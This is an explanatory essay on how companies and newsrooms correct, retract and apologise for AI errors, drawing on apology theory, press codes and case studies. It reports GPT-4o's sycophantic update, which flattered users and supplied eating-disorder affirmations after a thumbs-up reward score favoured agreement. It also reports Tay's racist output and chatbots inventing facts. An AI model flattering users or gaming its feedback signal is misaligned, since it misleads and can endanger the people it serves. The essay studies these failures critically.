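# How organisations correct and apologise for errors made by their AI systems

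## What counts as a correction, a retraction and an apology

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer customers' questions, summarise the news and advise citizens on public services, and they make mistakes in all of these roles. When a system states something false or harms someone, the organisation responsible can correct the record, apologise, compensate those who lost by the error, fix the system without announcing it, or do nothing. Newspapers, scientific journals and courts have dealt with error for much longer, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them. Philosophers and psychologists have also studied what makes a good apology and how people regain trust after a failure.

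### One false answer and the possible responses

An invented case shows how the responses differ. For two weeks in March, a chatbot on a shop's website tells customers that they can return opened goods for a refund, which the shop has never allowed. One customer reads this, buys headphones for £80, opens them, dislikes the sound and takes them back. The shop refuses the refund.

The shop could make a **silent fix**, a change to a system or text without telling those who saw the error. Staff would rewrite the chatbot's instructions and later customers would get the true policy, but the customer with the headphones would gain nothing. She may be worse off, because anyone who checks her story will get the right answer from the chatbot and may doubt that she ever got a wrong one.

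A **correction** is a public statement that says what was wrong and what is right: "From 3 to 17 March our chatbot said that customers could return opened goods. They cannot." Customers who have not yet opened what they bought can still act on this if they see it. An email to everyone who used the chatbot in those weeks will reach nearly all of them, while a notice on a help page will miss most. The correction comes too late to prevent the headphone customer's loss, but it gives her written proof of what she was told. A **self-correction** is a correction delivered by the same AI system that made the error, for example if the chatbot itself told her of its mistake.

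A **retraction** publicly withdraws a whole statement or work and tells people to stop relying on it. The model is scientific publishing, where the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals. *Amending the Scientific Record*, from the publisher MDPI, quotes COPE's definition of retraction as a way of alerting readers to articles so flawed that "their findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon". The shop might ask customers to disregard everything its chatbot said in March about returns and warranties. Unlike a correction, this covers answers that nobody has checked yet, but it may leave customers without the right answer. Journals also issue a provisional notice, called an expression of concern, while they investigate a problem. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, such a notice can end in no change,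 a correction, a retraction, or a doubt that nobody could resolve. A shop that suspects a wider fault could issue a similar notice while it investigates.

Compensation would give the customer her £80 back, possibly in private and without any admission. A **post-mortem** is a published account of what failed, why, and what has changed since. It would help her decide whether to believe the chatbot next time, and would probably help other businesses running the same software even more.

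An **apology** is a statement that acknowledges a wrong, accepts responsibility for it and expresses regret. It need not include a refund or state the correct policy, but it does establish between the shop and the customer that the misunderstanding was the shop's fault.

A correction, a retraction and an apology can each occur without the others. For many businesses, the cheapest option will be to fix the error without announcing it and refund anyone who complains forcefully enough. That may satisfy those who complained, but people who accepted the refusal never learn that they had grounds to object.

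### What a full apology contains

Writers disagree about how much an apology must include. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists modest core requirements: the speaker admits that the incident happened and was inappropriate, recognises responsibility, expresses regret and remorse, and declares an intention not to do it again. It places the philosopher Nick Smith at the strict end of the range. Smith uses his ideal, the **categorical apology**, as a benchmark for real apologies, most of which fall short. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises this ideal in twelve features, which fall into four groups.

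| Group | Feature | What the shop would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1. Sets out what happened, in an account that both sides accept | Give the dates, the false answer and the true policy |
| Facts | 4. Names each harm, with no lesser one standing in for a greater | Mention the lost £80 as well as the "confusion" |
| Responsibility | 2. Accepts blame | Say "we misinformed you" |
| Responsibility | 3. Comes from a party that is actually to blame | Speak for itself, and not through an uninvolved contractor |
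| Responsibility | 8. Regrets the act without conditions | Stop defending the decision to launch the chatbot unchecked |
| Recognition of the victim | 5. Names the moral principle at stake | Say that sellers owe buyers the truth about their terms |
| Recognition of the victim | 6. Shares that principle with the victim | Hold to it when the truth costs a sale |
| Recognition of the victim | 7. Treats the victim as a moral equal with a right to answer back | Let her dispute the shop's account |
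| Recognition of the victim | 9. Reaches the victim | Write to her |
| Recognition of the victim | 11. Has the right intentions behind it | Aim at her interests before its own reputation |
| Recognition of the victim | 12. Has fitting emotions behind it | Feel some guilt and sympathy |
| Reform | 10. Commits the speaker to change and to redress | Test the chatbot against the policy and refund her |

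Smith's first list of the elements of a categorical apology, in *The categorical apology* (2005), had nine. The list in *Apologies as Remedies, Apologies as Weapons* (Smith, 2017) has thirteen because it separates redress from reform.

Some of the features guard against common evasions. Smith warns of apologies for the "wrong wrong" and cites a bishop who, facing charges of sexual assault, apologised for breaking his vow of chastity. A company that regrets "any inconvenience" when its chatbot has cost people money does the same on a smaller scale. Smith also prefers "I was wrong" to "I am sorry", because people also say they are sorry about events they had no part in.

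Two of the features are hard to apply to any organisation. It is unclear whose guilt would count as the shop's, and as Smith observes, most people assume that a corporate apology exists to protect profits. Few people would demand the whole list over a pair of headphones. Smith reduces the ideal to four practical demands, which a review of *Justice Through Apologies* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists as a detailed account of what happened, acceptance of blame where it is due, compensation, and no repetition. These are a more useful test of a company's statement because a customer can check all four from outside the company.

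Most experiments use simpler categories. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, drew three types of apology from Smith's list:

- A **rote apology** only says sorry. The standard example is a bank's recorded message to callers on hold, which acknowledges the delay (feature 1) and reaches the caller (feature 9) but has little else. The shop's version is "We apologise for the error."
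- An **explanatory apology** adds the cause of the error and stresses features 1, 3 and 4: "We are sorry. Our chatbot was reading from another company's returns page."
- An **empathic apology** dwells on the harm to the person and stresses features 7, 8, 11 and 12: "We are sorry. You trusted our answer and it left you out of pocket."

None of the three emphasises accepting blame (feature 2) or reform (feature 10), the parts that are hardest for an organisation. So a finding that people prefer explanatory apologies, as Ashktorab and colleagues' participants generally did, does not show how they would respond to an organisation that accepted blame and changed its practices.

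### Who is in a position to apologise

Feature 3, standing, is particularly difficult with AI because several parties usually contribute to the error. The **developer** is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The **deployer** is the organisation that puts the system to use with customers, readers or citizens, and it may also be the developer. In the example, the shop is the deployer. It may have rented the chatbot from a software firm, which built it on a model from a large AI company. The false answer could have come from the model's tendency to invent plausible details, from the software firm's failure to connect the chatbot to the right page, or from an out-of-date document that the shop supplied. The customer cannot tell which, and the shop may not know either.

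*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general version of this difficulty, called the "responsibility gap". The designer of a complex system cannot fully control what it will do later and its user cannot fully oversee it, so neither clearly meets the usual conditions for blame. In the returns case the gap is narrower than this suggests, because people at the shop decided to let a chatbot state the shop's terms and decided how much to test it. Smith (2013) warns in *Just Apologies* that group apologies can let individual wrongdoers hide behind the group, and his later essay recommends tracing a blamed "policy" or "practice" back to the people who chose it. The same question of who made the choices arises when an organisation says "the AI made a mistake".

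Smith also separates blame from the duty to put things right, since a person can have the job of fixing a problem that someone else caused. The shop can therefore refund the headphones at once and argue with its supplier afterwards. It cannot easily apologise categorically for a fault that was wholly the supplier's. It could still offer what Smith calls a value-declaring apology, in which a group announces its commitment to a principle without accepting blame for the past. "We take accuracy seriously" is a statement of this kind, so it is not an admission of blame.

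The chatbot itself might also count as the one apologising. Chatbots apologise readily, but Magnus and colleagues say they can only imitate an apology.

### How the organisation explains the failure

An apology usually states or implies a cause. The speaker may blame itself, which is an **internal attribution** ("we did not check the answers"), or blame circumstances or other parties, which is an **external attribution** ("our supplier's software malfunctioned"). Harland and colleagues found apologies in the research literature that shifted blame to the user, a third party or the environment. An external attribution may be an excuse, but it may also be true, and if a developer's model caused the error, an honest deployer will have to say so.

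People also judge what sort of failure it was. Psychologists distinguish a **competence violation**, a breach of trust that people blame on lack of ability, from an **integrity violation**, which they blame on dishonesty or bad values. The same false sentence from the shop's chatbot can be a competence violation if the shop carelessly gave it the wrong document, or an integrity violation if managers noticed the error and left it alone because sales had gone up.

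The distinction matters because people weigh evidence about competence and integrity differently. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains that one excellent performance is strong evidence of ability, while one poor performance says little because able people sometimes perform badly. An honest act proves little because dishonest people behave honestly when it suits them, but people assume that only the dishonest commit a dishonest act. The paper gives the examples of a batter who is considered a home run hitter after one home run and a person who is considered an embezzler after one embezzlement. An organisation that apologises for a competence violation therefore admits to something observers already partly discount, whereas one that apologises for an integrity violation confirms what they feared. This gives organisations a motive to describe their failures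 as technical.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Much of the research treats an apology as a form of **trust repair**, meaning anything done to restore people's willingness to rely on a person, organisation or system after a failure. Whether an apology is found to have worked depends on what the researchers measure.

**Trust** is an attitude, which Kim and colleagues define as the intention to accept vulnerability based on positive expectations about someone else. **Reliance** is behaviour, such as acting on a chatbot's answer. People often have one without the other. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had a low opinion of AI systems' mathematics but used them anyway, one of them because nothing else was available at two in the morning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reviews research which found that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how far people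 rely on an AI system but not how far they trust it. A customer may therefore forgive the shop but never use its chatbot again, or stay angry but keep using it because the shop has closed its phone line.

Neither measure shows whether people are right to trust or rely on an AI system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The matching idea for trust, the attitude, is **warranted trust**. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) starts from a "contract", a particular thing the user expects the system to do, such as stating the returns policy correctly. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. The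 paper gives the example of a user who trusts a system for its polished interface. This trust is unwarranted even if the system happens to be good, because it would stay the same if the system got worse.

Their test, which follows from the definition, is to measure trust, change the system's actual performance, and measure trust again. If trust does not change, it was not warranted. For the shop, this would mean sending every customer the same apology while repairing the chatbot for only half of them. If trust rose equally in both halves and stayed there, the wording of the apology would have produced the increase. This is a real danger, because Harland and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system's promise to do better raised trust at first, although the system did not improve. A truthful post-mortem is less open to this problem because its content depends on what the organisation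 has repaired.

Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for machines at all. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) sets out the view that genuine trust requires goodwill and moral obligation in whoever is trusted, so people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a bridge. The objection is weaker for trust in the shop, because the shop is made up of people who can keep or break their word.

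### What the evidence can show

Few studies examine AI errors and their aftermath, so some of the best evidence comes from neighbouring fields. Newspaper audits, in which researchers check published stories and count how many errors drew a correction, can show how often errors go uncorrected in a trade with settled rules for them, but they provide no direct evidence about AI. Companies' own statements show what a company was willing to admit and when, but they may be incomplete, and companies that fix errors silently issue no statement. Journalists' case reports can fill some of these gaps, mostly for failures large or funny enough to attract attention. Legal records are more reliable on facts and remedies, but customers seldom sue over losses as small as £80.

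Controlled tests provide two further kinds of evidence. Researchers can check whether a correction or retraction has reached an AI system by questioning the system, though this measures its output and not the effect on readers. Experiments with people can isolate the effect of an apology's wording, usually after a failure that the researchers invented. Jacovi and colleagues object that asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task does not measure trust, because the participants have nothing at risk. Smith criticises some researchers for counting every "sorry" as an apology, including "I'm sorry you feel that way". The largest gap concerns reform, because among the studies of AI apologies published between 2020 and 2023, Harland and colleagues found none with human participants that directly examined what happens when a system apologises and then does better.

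## How newspapers correct errors, and how often they do

Newspapers have long printed corrections of their own mistakes, and many of them publish the rules they follow. The rules differ in detail, and no single code sets out every duty, but between them they contain five standards. A correction should be:

- **prompt**, appearing soon after the editors learn of the error
- **prominent**, so that people who saw the error are likely to see the correction
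- **specific** about what was wrong and what is right
- **attached** to the original article, where later readers will find it
- **kept on record**, so that anyone can still find out years later that the article was once wrong

An organisation whose chatbot has misinformed people could adopt the same standards, though newspapers seldom meet them and some are hard to apply to a chatbot.

### Where the standards come from

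The New York Times began printing all its corrections on its second page in 1972. Gateway Journalism Review's *Monumental muckups memorialized* credits the practice to the editor A. M. Rosenthal. Other papers copied it, and many readers learned where to look, according to the Online News Association's *Corrections*. But this puts the correction of a front-page error on page 2, so some papers think the page with the error should at least carry a reference to the correction.

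In Britain, the Editors' Code of Practice requires newspapers to correct a significant inaccuracy "promptly and with due prominence" and to publish an apology where appropriate. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a press regulator, decides how much prominence is due. IPSO's *Due prominence in printed media* (2022) explains that this depends on how serious the error was, where it appeared and what its consequences were, among other things. A correction ordered by IPSO usually has to go on the same page as the original article or further forward. An established corrections column can be an exception, because regular readers know where it is. The Press and Journal once offered to correct an error from page 3 on page 5 or 6, where it usually put corrections. IPSO refused, because a place that moves between two pages is not an established column. The newspaper had to run the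 correction on page 3 or earlier and on its homepage, and it later set up a proper corrections column.

Front-page corrections cause more argument, because front pages sell newspapers and have little room. IPSO reserves them for the most serious cases and often requires only a front-page reference to a correction inside. It ordered such a reference from Metro, which had wrongly reported on its front page that more people were dying of illnesses at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. Woman's Own had to print its reference on the cover, in the same size of type as the sub-headline about the original story. 5RB's *Separate rulings relating to the Daily Telegraph and The Times* describes a case against The Times in which IPSO also required a link on the website's homepage for at least 48 hours.

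Under its corrections policy, The Washington Post aims to tell readers "what was wrong and what is correct". The Associated Press, a news agency, requires its journalists to use the word "correction". Its guidelines, quoted in Granite State News Collaborative's *What happens when a mistake is made?*, rule out euphemisms such as "recasts" and "minor edits".

Journalists disagree about whether a correction should repeat the error. The Washington Post told staff in an internal memo that its corrections generally "do say exactly what was wrong", according to the journalism institute Poynter (2013). Scolman reports in *Correcting the record* that Peggy Ackerman of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, advises giving the right information and leaving out the wrong. Repeating a falsehood may help to spread it, but leaving it out can make a correction nearly useless. The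 Post once told online readers that it had "incorrectly described" a navy captain's build, and that the right word was "muscular". Only the print edition gave the original description, as Poynter (2013) pointed out in another article, so online readers had to guess what it was.

Attaching a correction to the original article became practical only when articles moved online, because a printed page cannot be changed. Under IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media*, the correction required depends on what the editors have done with the original. If they have amended the text, a footnote may be enough. If they have left the false text in place, the correction may have to go directly under the headline. If they have deleted the article, they will usually have to publish a separate correction. IPSO also generally expects a newspaper to correct an error on the platform where it appeared, so an error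 in an Instagram Story should be corrected in another Story. Under the Post's policy, staff who send a false news alert should send a second alert with the right information.

The Post also turns down requests to remove articles from its website, but it will investigate a complaint and correct the article if necessary. The Washington Times notes each correction on the story and lists it on a public page. Such a list lets readers discover that something they read last week has since changed, as the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) explained when the New York Times redesigned its own corrections page. According to another CJR article, the New York Times has corrected stories years after publication, because search engines had begun to lead readers into its archive.

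The codes are vaguest about how quickly errors should be corrected. CJR has reported that an editor's note about a broad failing at the New York Times can take days or months to appear, much longer than a simple correction. In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some dating back to 2004. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, recounts this in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, and his own research suggests the Post was not unusual.

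### How many errors newspapers correct

Maier measured how often newspapers correct their errors by asking the people they had written about. His team studied ten daily newspapers in US cities, including the Miami Herald and the Philadelphia Inquirer. Starting on an arbitrary date, they clipped every locally produced story with a byline from the front, metro, business and lifestyle pages, leaving out sport, columns and reviews. They collected 400 stories from each of eight papers and 200 from each of the other two, for a total of 3,600. They sent a questionnaire to one main source in each story who had seen or taken part in the events. According to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007), they waited until they had collected all the stories before sending the questionnaires, so that reporters would not learn their work was being checked.

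About 69% of the sources answered. They reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, or about half of the stories with a completed questionnaire. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, slightly under 2%. The best of the ten newspapers corrected 4.2%, according to Jack Shafer's Slate article on the research.

These figures depend on the sources' judgement. Maier counted only "hard" errors, such as wrong names and addresses, which are less open to dispute than complaints about tone. But he assumed that the sources were right, and some will have misremembered or disliked an accurate story. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because if half of the 1,220 stories had contained no error, and all 23 corrections had been for real errors, the correction rate would still have been below 4%. A better objection is that most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title,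 and Maier doubts that a newspaper should correct every one.

Editors can also point out that only about one in ten of the sources who found an error had reported it to the newspaper. Some of the others thought the error too trivial, some thought a correction would do little good, and some feared that the paper would retaliate. But reporting an error made little difference. Newspapers published corrections in four of the 130 cases where sources said they had reported an error (3%), and for 19 of the other 1,090 stories (just under 2%). With so few corrections, the exact gap between the two rates means little. Maier could not establish why the complaints failed. The sources may have told the wrong person, or the journalists may have disagreed with them or ignored them.

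Journalists have a much higher opinion of their own practice. Maier cites surveys in which most US newspaper editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error. They may believe this partly because few of them face any penalty for neglecting a correction request.

The number of corrections a newspaper prints is a poor measure of its accuracy. The New York Times averaged about one a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was publishing a phone number and an email address for complaints. Shafer argues that the increase reflects rigour, and evidence from National Public Radio, a US broadcaster, supports him. After it adopted a stricter corrections policy, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. The new policy is a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in errors. Similarly, if a company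 has never published a correction for its chatbot, that is not evidence that the chatbot is accurate.

Published corrections often leave out basic information. Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University studied 600 corrections from 70 newspapers. *Forget the Error* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2007) reports that only 30% of them gave the date of the error, very few explained how it had happened, and almost none said what the paper would do to prevent another. The researchers' sample came from Regret the Error, a website that collects corrections, so it may not be typical. Some omissions are deliberate. Kirstie Hettinga, a professor at California Lutheran University who has studied how journalists experience error, recommends leaving out the cause because readers "don't care about that". This is reasonable for a misspelt name, but it is bad advice when the cause may have produced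 other errors that nobody has found yet, as is often the case with a faulty AI tool.

Both studies are almost twenty years old and mainly describe print. Online, editors can correct an error within minutes, but they can also "scrub" it, journalists' term for fixing an error silently or deleting it without explanation. In 2009 Maier wrote that nobody had properly tested the popular claim that errors are corrected faster online, and good figures for online corrections are still scarce. Scrubbing makes them hard to collect, since a researcher would have to save each article at publication and compare it with later versions. More recent evidence comes mostly from people who advise newsrooms. Joy Mayer, who runs Trusting News, told Scolman that reporters are often unaware of their own newsroom's corrections policy and that editors apply it unevenly. Because a policy alone is weak evidence that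 a site corrects its errors, NewsGuard gives sites credit only for corrections they have published.

### What newsrooms did after publishing AI errors

When a newspaper publishes text from an AI tool under its own name, its ordinary duties apply. The text appears on a specific page on a specific date, and every reader sees the same words. Press Gazette, a trade publication, keeps a running list of cases in which publishing AI text went wrong (Tobitt, 2026, in *AI in journalism*). The list covers only outlets that were caught, but their responses differ widely.

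One of the fullest responses came from the technology site Ars Technica in early 2026, after it published quotations from a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh, that he had never said. The reporter, Benj Edwards, later said he had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from a blog post. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes, mistook it for a quotation and did not check it against the post.

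Ars Technica retracted the article. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote that it had contained fabricated quotations, called this "a serious failure of our standards", and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. He added that the site had reviewed recent work and found no further problems. Edwards apologised separately, in a statement quoted by Aftermath, and said his co-author had no part in the error. The site fired him and later banned the use of AI to extract or summarise material that would be attributed to a named source.

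These steps meet most of Smith's practical requirements for an apology. The new rule also suggests that Edwards was not solely at fault. The old policy prohibited publishing AI-generated material, and he had thought he was only using AI to find genuine quotations.

Another case allows a direct comparison, because four publications had to deal with the same freelance writer. An editor in Toronto suspected the writer of using AI and inventing interviews, and all four removed articles by her. Their explanations ranged from a few words to a full account:

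| Publication | What readers learned about the removed article |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | The removal was for "editorial standards reasons" |
| Outrider | The article did not meet its standards, and it regretted "the error" without naming one |
| Dwell | After an investigation it had "retracted" the article, and it apologised to readers and to the sources cited |
| Journal of the Law Society of Scotland | The quotations were probably fabricated, the editor apologised to readers and to the people quoted, and a review of procedures was under way |

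Only the Scottish journal's readers could tell what was wrong. The Guardian did not say in its notice whether the article contained a falsehood or had broken a house rule, so anyone who had repeated a fact from it could not tell whether that fact was true.

Readers learn even less when a newspaper removes an error without telling them. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee, a Californian newspaper, published a story about several women's allegations against a congressman. Its owner, McClatchy, had used an AI tool to adapt staff reporting for other audiences, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The original reporters had checked the text and missed the mistake. *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026) reports that when someone noticed it, the newspaper deleted the sentence and published no correction, apparently against company policy. A McClatchy executive said that an editor had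 made the change because it was "unclear" which witness had made a certain statement, which would mean the sentence was confusing rather than wrong. Readers who saw only the first version may still attribute one woman's statement to another, and without a correction they have had no reason to check.

Some silent changes matter less. In May 2026 The Telegraph removed a stray paragraph in which a chatbot had offered "two additional subheads" for a story about Donald Trump's dealings with China. The newspaper declined to comment. The paragraph contained no false information about Trump or China, so there was little to correct, but removing it hid a sign that a chatbot had probably helped to write or edit the story.

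A retraction can also be right when nobody has found a mistake. In September 2026 Science magazine withdrew an article after learning that its author had impersonated a real journalist. The editors said they had found no specific errors so far, although two quotations had appeared in earlier stories by other people. A correction could not have solved the problem, because the editors no longer had reason to believe the rest of the article.

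Good correction notices often come late. The New York Times took more than two weeks to correct a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI tool's summary of his views. Its note explained the error and criticised the reporter for not checking, and the amended article quotes what Poilievre said. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who wrote a blog about journalism, noticed late in 2025 that two of his posts contained quotations invented by AI. He did not correct them then, though he has since admitted that he should have. In 2026 a Dutch newspaper reported unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 posts.

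The technology site CNET published 77 articles written with an AI tool. After outsiders found mistakes in one of them, its staff audited the rest, and CNET issued corrections on 41 of the 77 (53%). A few needed substantial correction, while others had transposed numbers or incomplete company names. Maier's sources found errors in a similar share of stories by human reporters, but the two counts used different definitions, so they don't establish whether the AI tool was worse. Maier's newspapers corrected about 1% of all the stories whose sources answered. Different definitions can't explain such a large gap in correction rates, and the most likely reason for it is that CNET reread all the articles.

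### Politico's two AI tools

The longest dispute over these duties began in August 2024 at Politico, a US political news organisation, when its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, filed a grievance over AI. The union's first contract, ratified earlier that year, required the company to give 60 days' notice of AI tools that would materially affect jobs, and to bargain over them. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

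One of the tools, Live Summaries, produced running coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Politico placed the summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing. One of them used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook prohibits, and misattributed political actions. In a statement before the hearing, the PEN Guild (2025) alleged that the company had "quietly removed" these errors and bypassed its usual corrections procedure.

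The other tool, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for policy professionals. MediaPost's *AI Fail* describes how it used Politico's archive to write a report on whatever niche subject the subscriber chose. Staff tested it by asking about organisations that do not exist. Asked what the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" were lobbying Congress about, it produced a plausible report saying the weavers were worried about data privacy and the plumbers wanted a tax break on tips. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, also describes a report that treated the end of Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights, as a future possibility. The court had overturned it in 2022, and Politico had been the first to report that the decision was coming.

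Politico's product team fixed the Roe v. Wade error after the newsroom raised it. The fix helped anyone who asked for a report afterwards, but a subscriber who already had the false report would need a message from Politico to learn that it was wrong.

Politico's managers described Report-Builder as something like a search engine for the outlet's journalism, still in testing and labelled as such, and argued that newsroom standards did not apply to it. At the arbitration hearing in July 2025, the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, was asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles. He replied that the information "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no". But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom", because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't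 be held to editorial standards*).

Report-Builder produced 500-word reports under Politico's brand, with headlines and citations to its reporters' work, and subscribers paid for them because of Politico's reputation. That weakens the comparison with a search engine, though people do expect less of a list of results than of an article. The argument about the newsroom is weaker still. The union was complaining partly about the lack of editorial review, so that lack can hardly be the excuse. Otherwise, any publisher could avoid its own standards by assigning a product to its engineers.

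The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract with both tools by failing to give notice, bargain and provide human oversight. According to the PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he also found that the Live Summaries "were not corrected" despite their factual errors. This is consistent with the claim that Politico had quietly removed some of them, if a correction means a notice that readers can see. He concluded that where accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

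Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would keep to the contract. Their statement is mostly about competition and the need to adapt quickly (printed in full in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). It refers to "our use of some AI-powered products" but not to the errors, and it contains no apology. In May 2026, after months of negotiation, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (PEN Guild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

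The union won because its contract gave it rights to notice and bargaining. Readers and subscribers had no such rights, and the remedy reflects this. It prevents further errors from these two tools, but the union's announcement includes nothing about telling subscribers which of their old reports were false.

### Applying the standards to a chatbot's answer

Politico could have corrected Live Summaries in the usual way, by adding a note to the page where they appeared. Report-Builder's reports are harder to correct because it wrote a new one for each request, much as a chatbot does. A chatbot's answer is private, so there is no public page for a notice, and another person may get a different answer to the same question. The shop whose chatbot wrongly told customers that they could return opened headphones would have difficulty meeting each of the five standards.

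Prompt correction depends on someone noticing the error. Newspapers learn of many errors from the people in their stories, who know the facts and can read what the paper published. The shop's customer asked about returns because she did not know the policy, and nobody else saw the answer, so she will probably discover the error only when the shop refuses her refund. A quick correction also does less good than it would in a newspaper, because a corrected article protects everyone who reads it afterwards and nobody else will read the answer she was given.

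IPSO judges a correction's prominence by comparing its position with that of the error. The chatbot gave the false answer in the customer's own conversation, so the nearest equivalent is a message in the same conversation or an email to her. This follows the rule that an error in an Instagram Story should be corrected in an Instagram Story. The shop can do this only if it has kept the conversation and knows how to reach her, and many people use such chatbots without logging in. A homepage notice would be prominent in the newspaper sense, but most people who saw it would never have received the false answer.

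It is difficult to write a specific correction when a chatbot has given different answers to different people. A newspaper can quote its mistake because it printed one version. The shop's chatbot may have promised refunds to some customers, given others the true policy and told a few that they could exchange opened goods. A general notice could say only that "some answers about returns were wrong", and a customer who read it would not know whether hers was among them. To tell her, the shop would have to search its records and write to each customer about the answer they received. CNET's staff could reread 77 articles, but a busy chatbot may produce that many answers in a few minutes. The shop would probably need software to do the search, and the software would miss some cases.

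If the service saves past conversations, the shop could attach a note to the false answer, and the customer would see it if she went back to check. But she may never go back, and the note won't appear in a screenshot she has already sent to a friend or a sentence she has copied into an email. Newspaper articles can also spread in copies, but anyone who doubts a copy can look up the original, whereas only the customer and the shop can look up her conversation.

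Keeping a record is much easier. The shop could maintain a public page listing each false statement its chatbot was known to have made, the dates when customers might have seen it, the correct information, and roughly how many conversations contained it. This would require no customer names or new technology.

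## What AI developers have said after public failures

AI developers have no equivalent of the Editors' Code, but they often publish a statement after an embarrassing failure. For example, Microsoft apologised for an abusive chatbot in 2016. In 2025, OpenAI explained its chatbot's excessive flattery, and xAI apologised for a chatbot that praised Adolf Hitler. OpenAI withdrew some faulty mathematics in 2026.

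In each of the four cases, the company investigated itself and chose what to publish, and outsiders could not see the internal messages that might confirm or contradict its account. These statements are probably fuller than most, because all four cases attracted wide attention and companies have less reason to explain a failure when they expect little publicity.

### Microsoft on Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that wrote like a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was repeating users' racist remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

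Microsoft initially blamed users for the behaviour of its chatbot Tay. On Thursday a spokesperson described "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft apologised on Friday, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". He still described a coordinated attack, but called Microsoft's failure to prepare for it a critical oversight and took full responsibility for not seeing it coming.

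Lee was right that some users set out to corrupt Tay and that Microsoft failed to prepare for them. Critics also pointed out this failure, according to an ethics blog at Santa Clara University. But Lee accepted responsibility only for a lack of foresight, not for the decision to launch Tay. He also wrote that the tweets did not represent how Microsoft had designed Tay, which is only partly true because Microsoft had built it to learn from the people it talked to. He did not describe any of the tweets or apologise to anyone they had insulted.

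Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* recounts that five days later Microsoft put Tay back on Twitter by mistake while testing it, and Tay posted about drugs before the company shut it down again. The accident doesn't show that Lee was insincere, but it broke his promise, which depended on ordinary controls over who could switch the chatbot on. His apology had not mentioned those controls.

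### OpenAI on the flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some results were silly, but others were dangerous. In one test, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. One began "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

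OpenAI completed the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff had concluded that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The sycophantic version was in general use for three or four days, in a product that 500 million people used each week.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The post said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users, and admitted "We fell short". It also said that a single default personality could not suit every preference among so many people. This makes the problem sound partly like a matter of taste, although the post acknowledged that sycophantic answers can cause distress. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" and found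 it more notable that OpenAI had published anything at all.

Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller account. During one stage of training, a model writes answers that receive automated scores, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. The April update had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new score probably rewarded agreement. It also weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and thought that other changes in the same update might have contributed.

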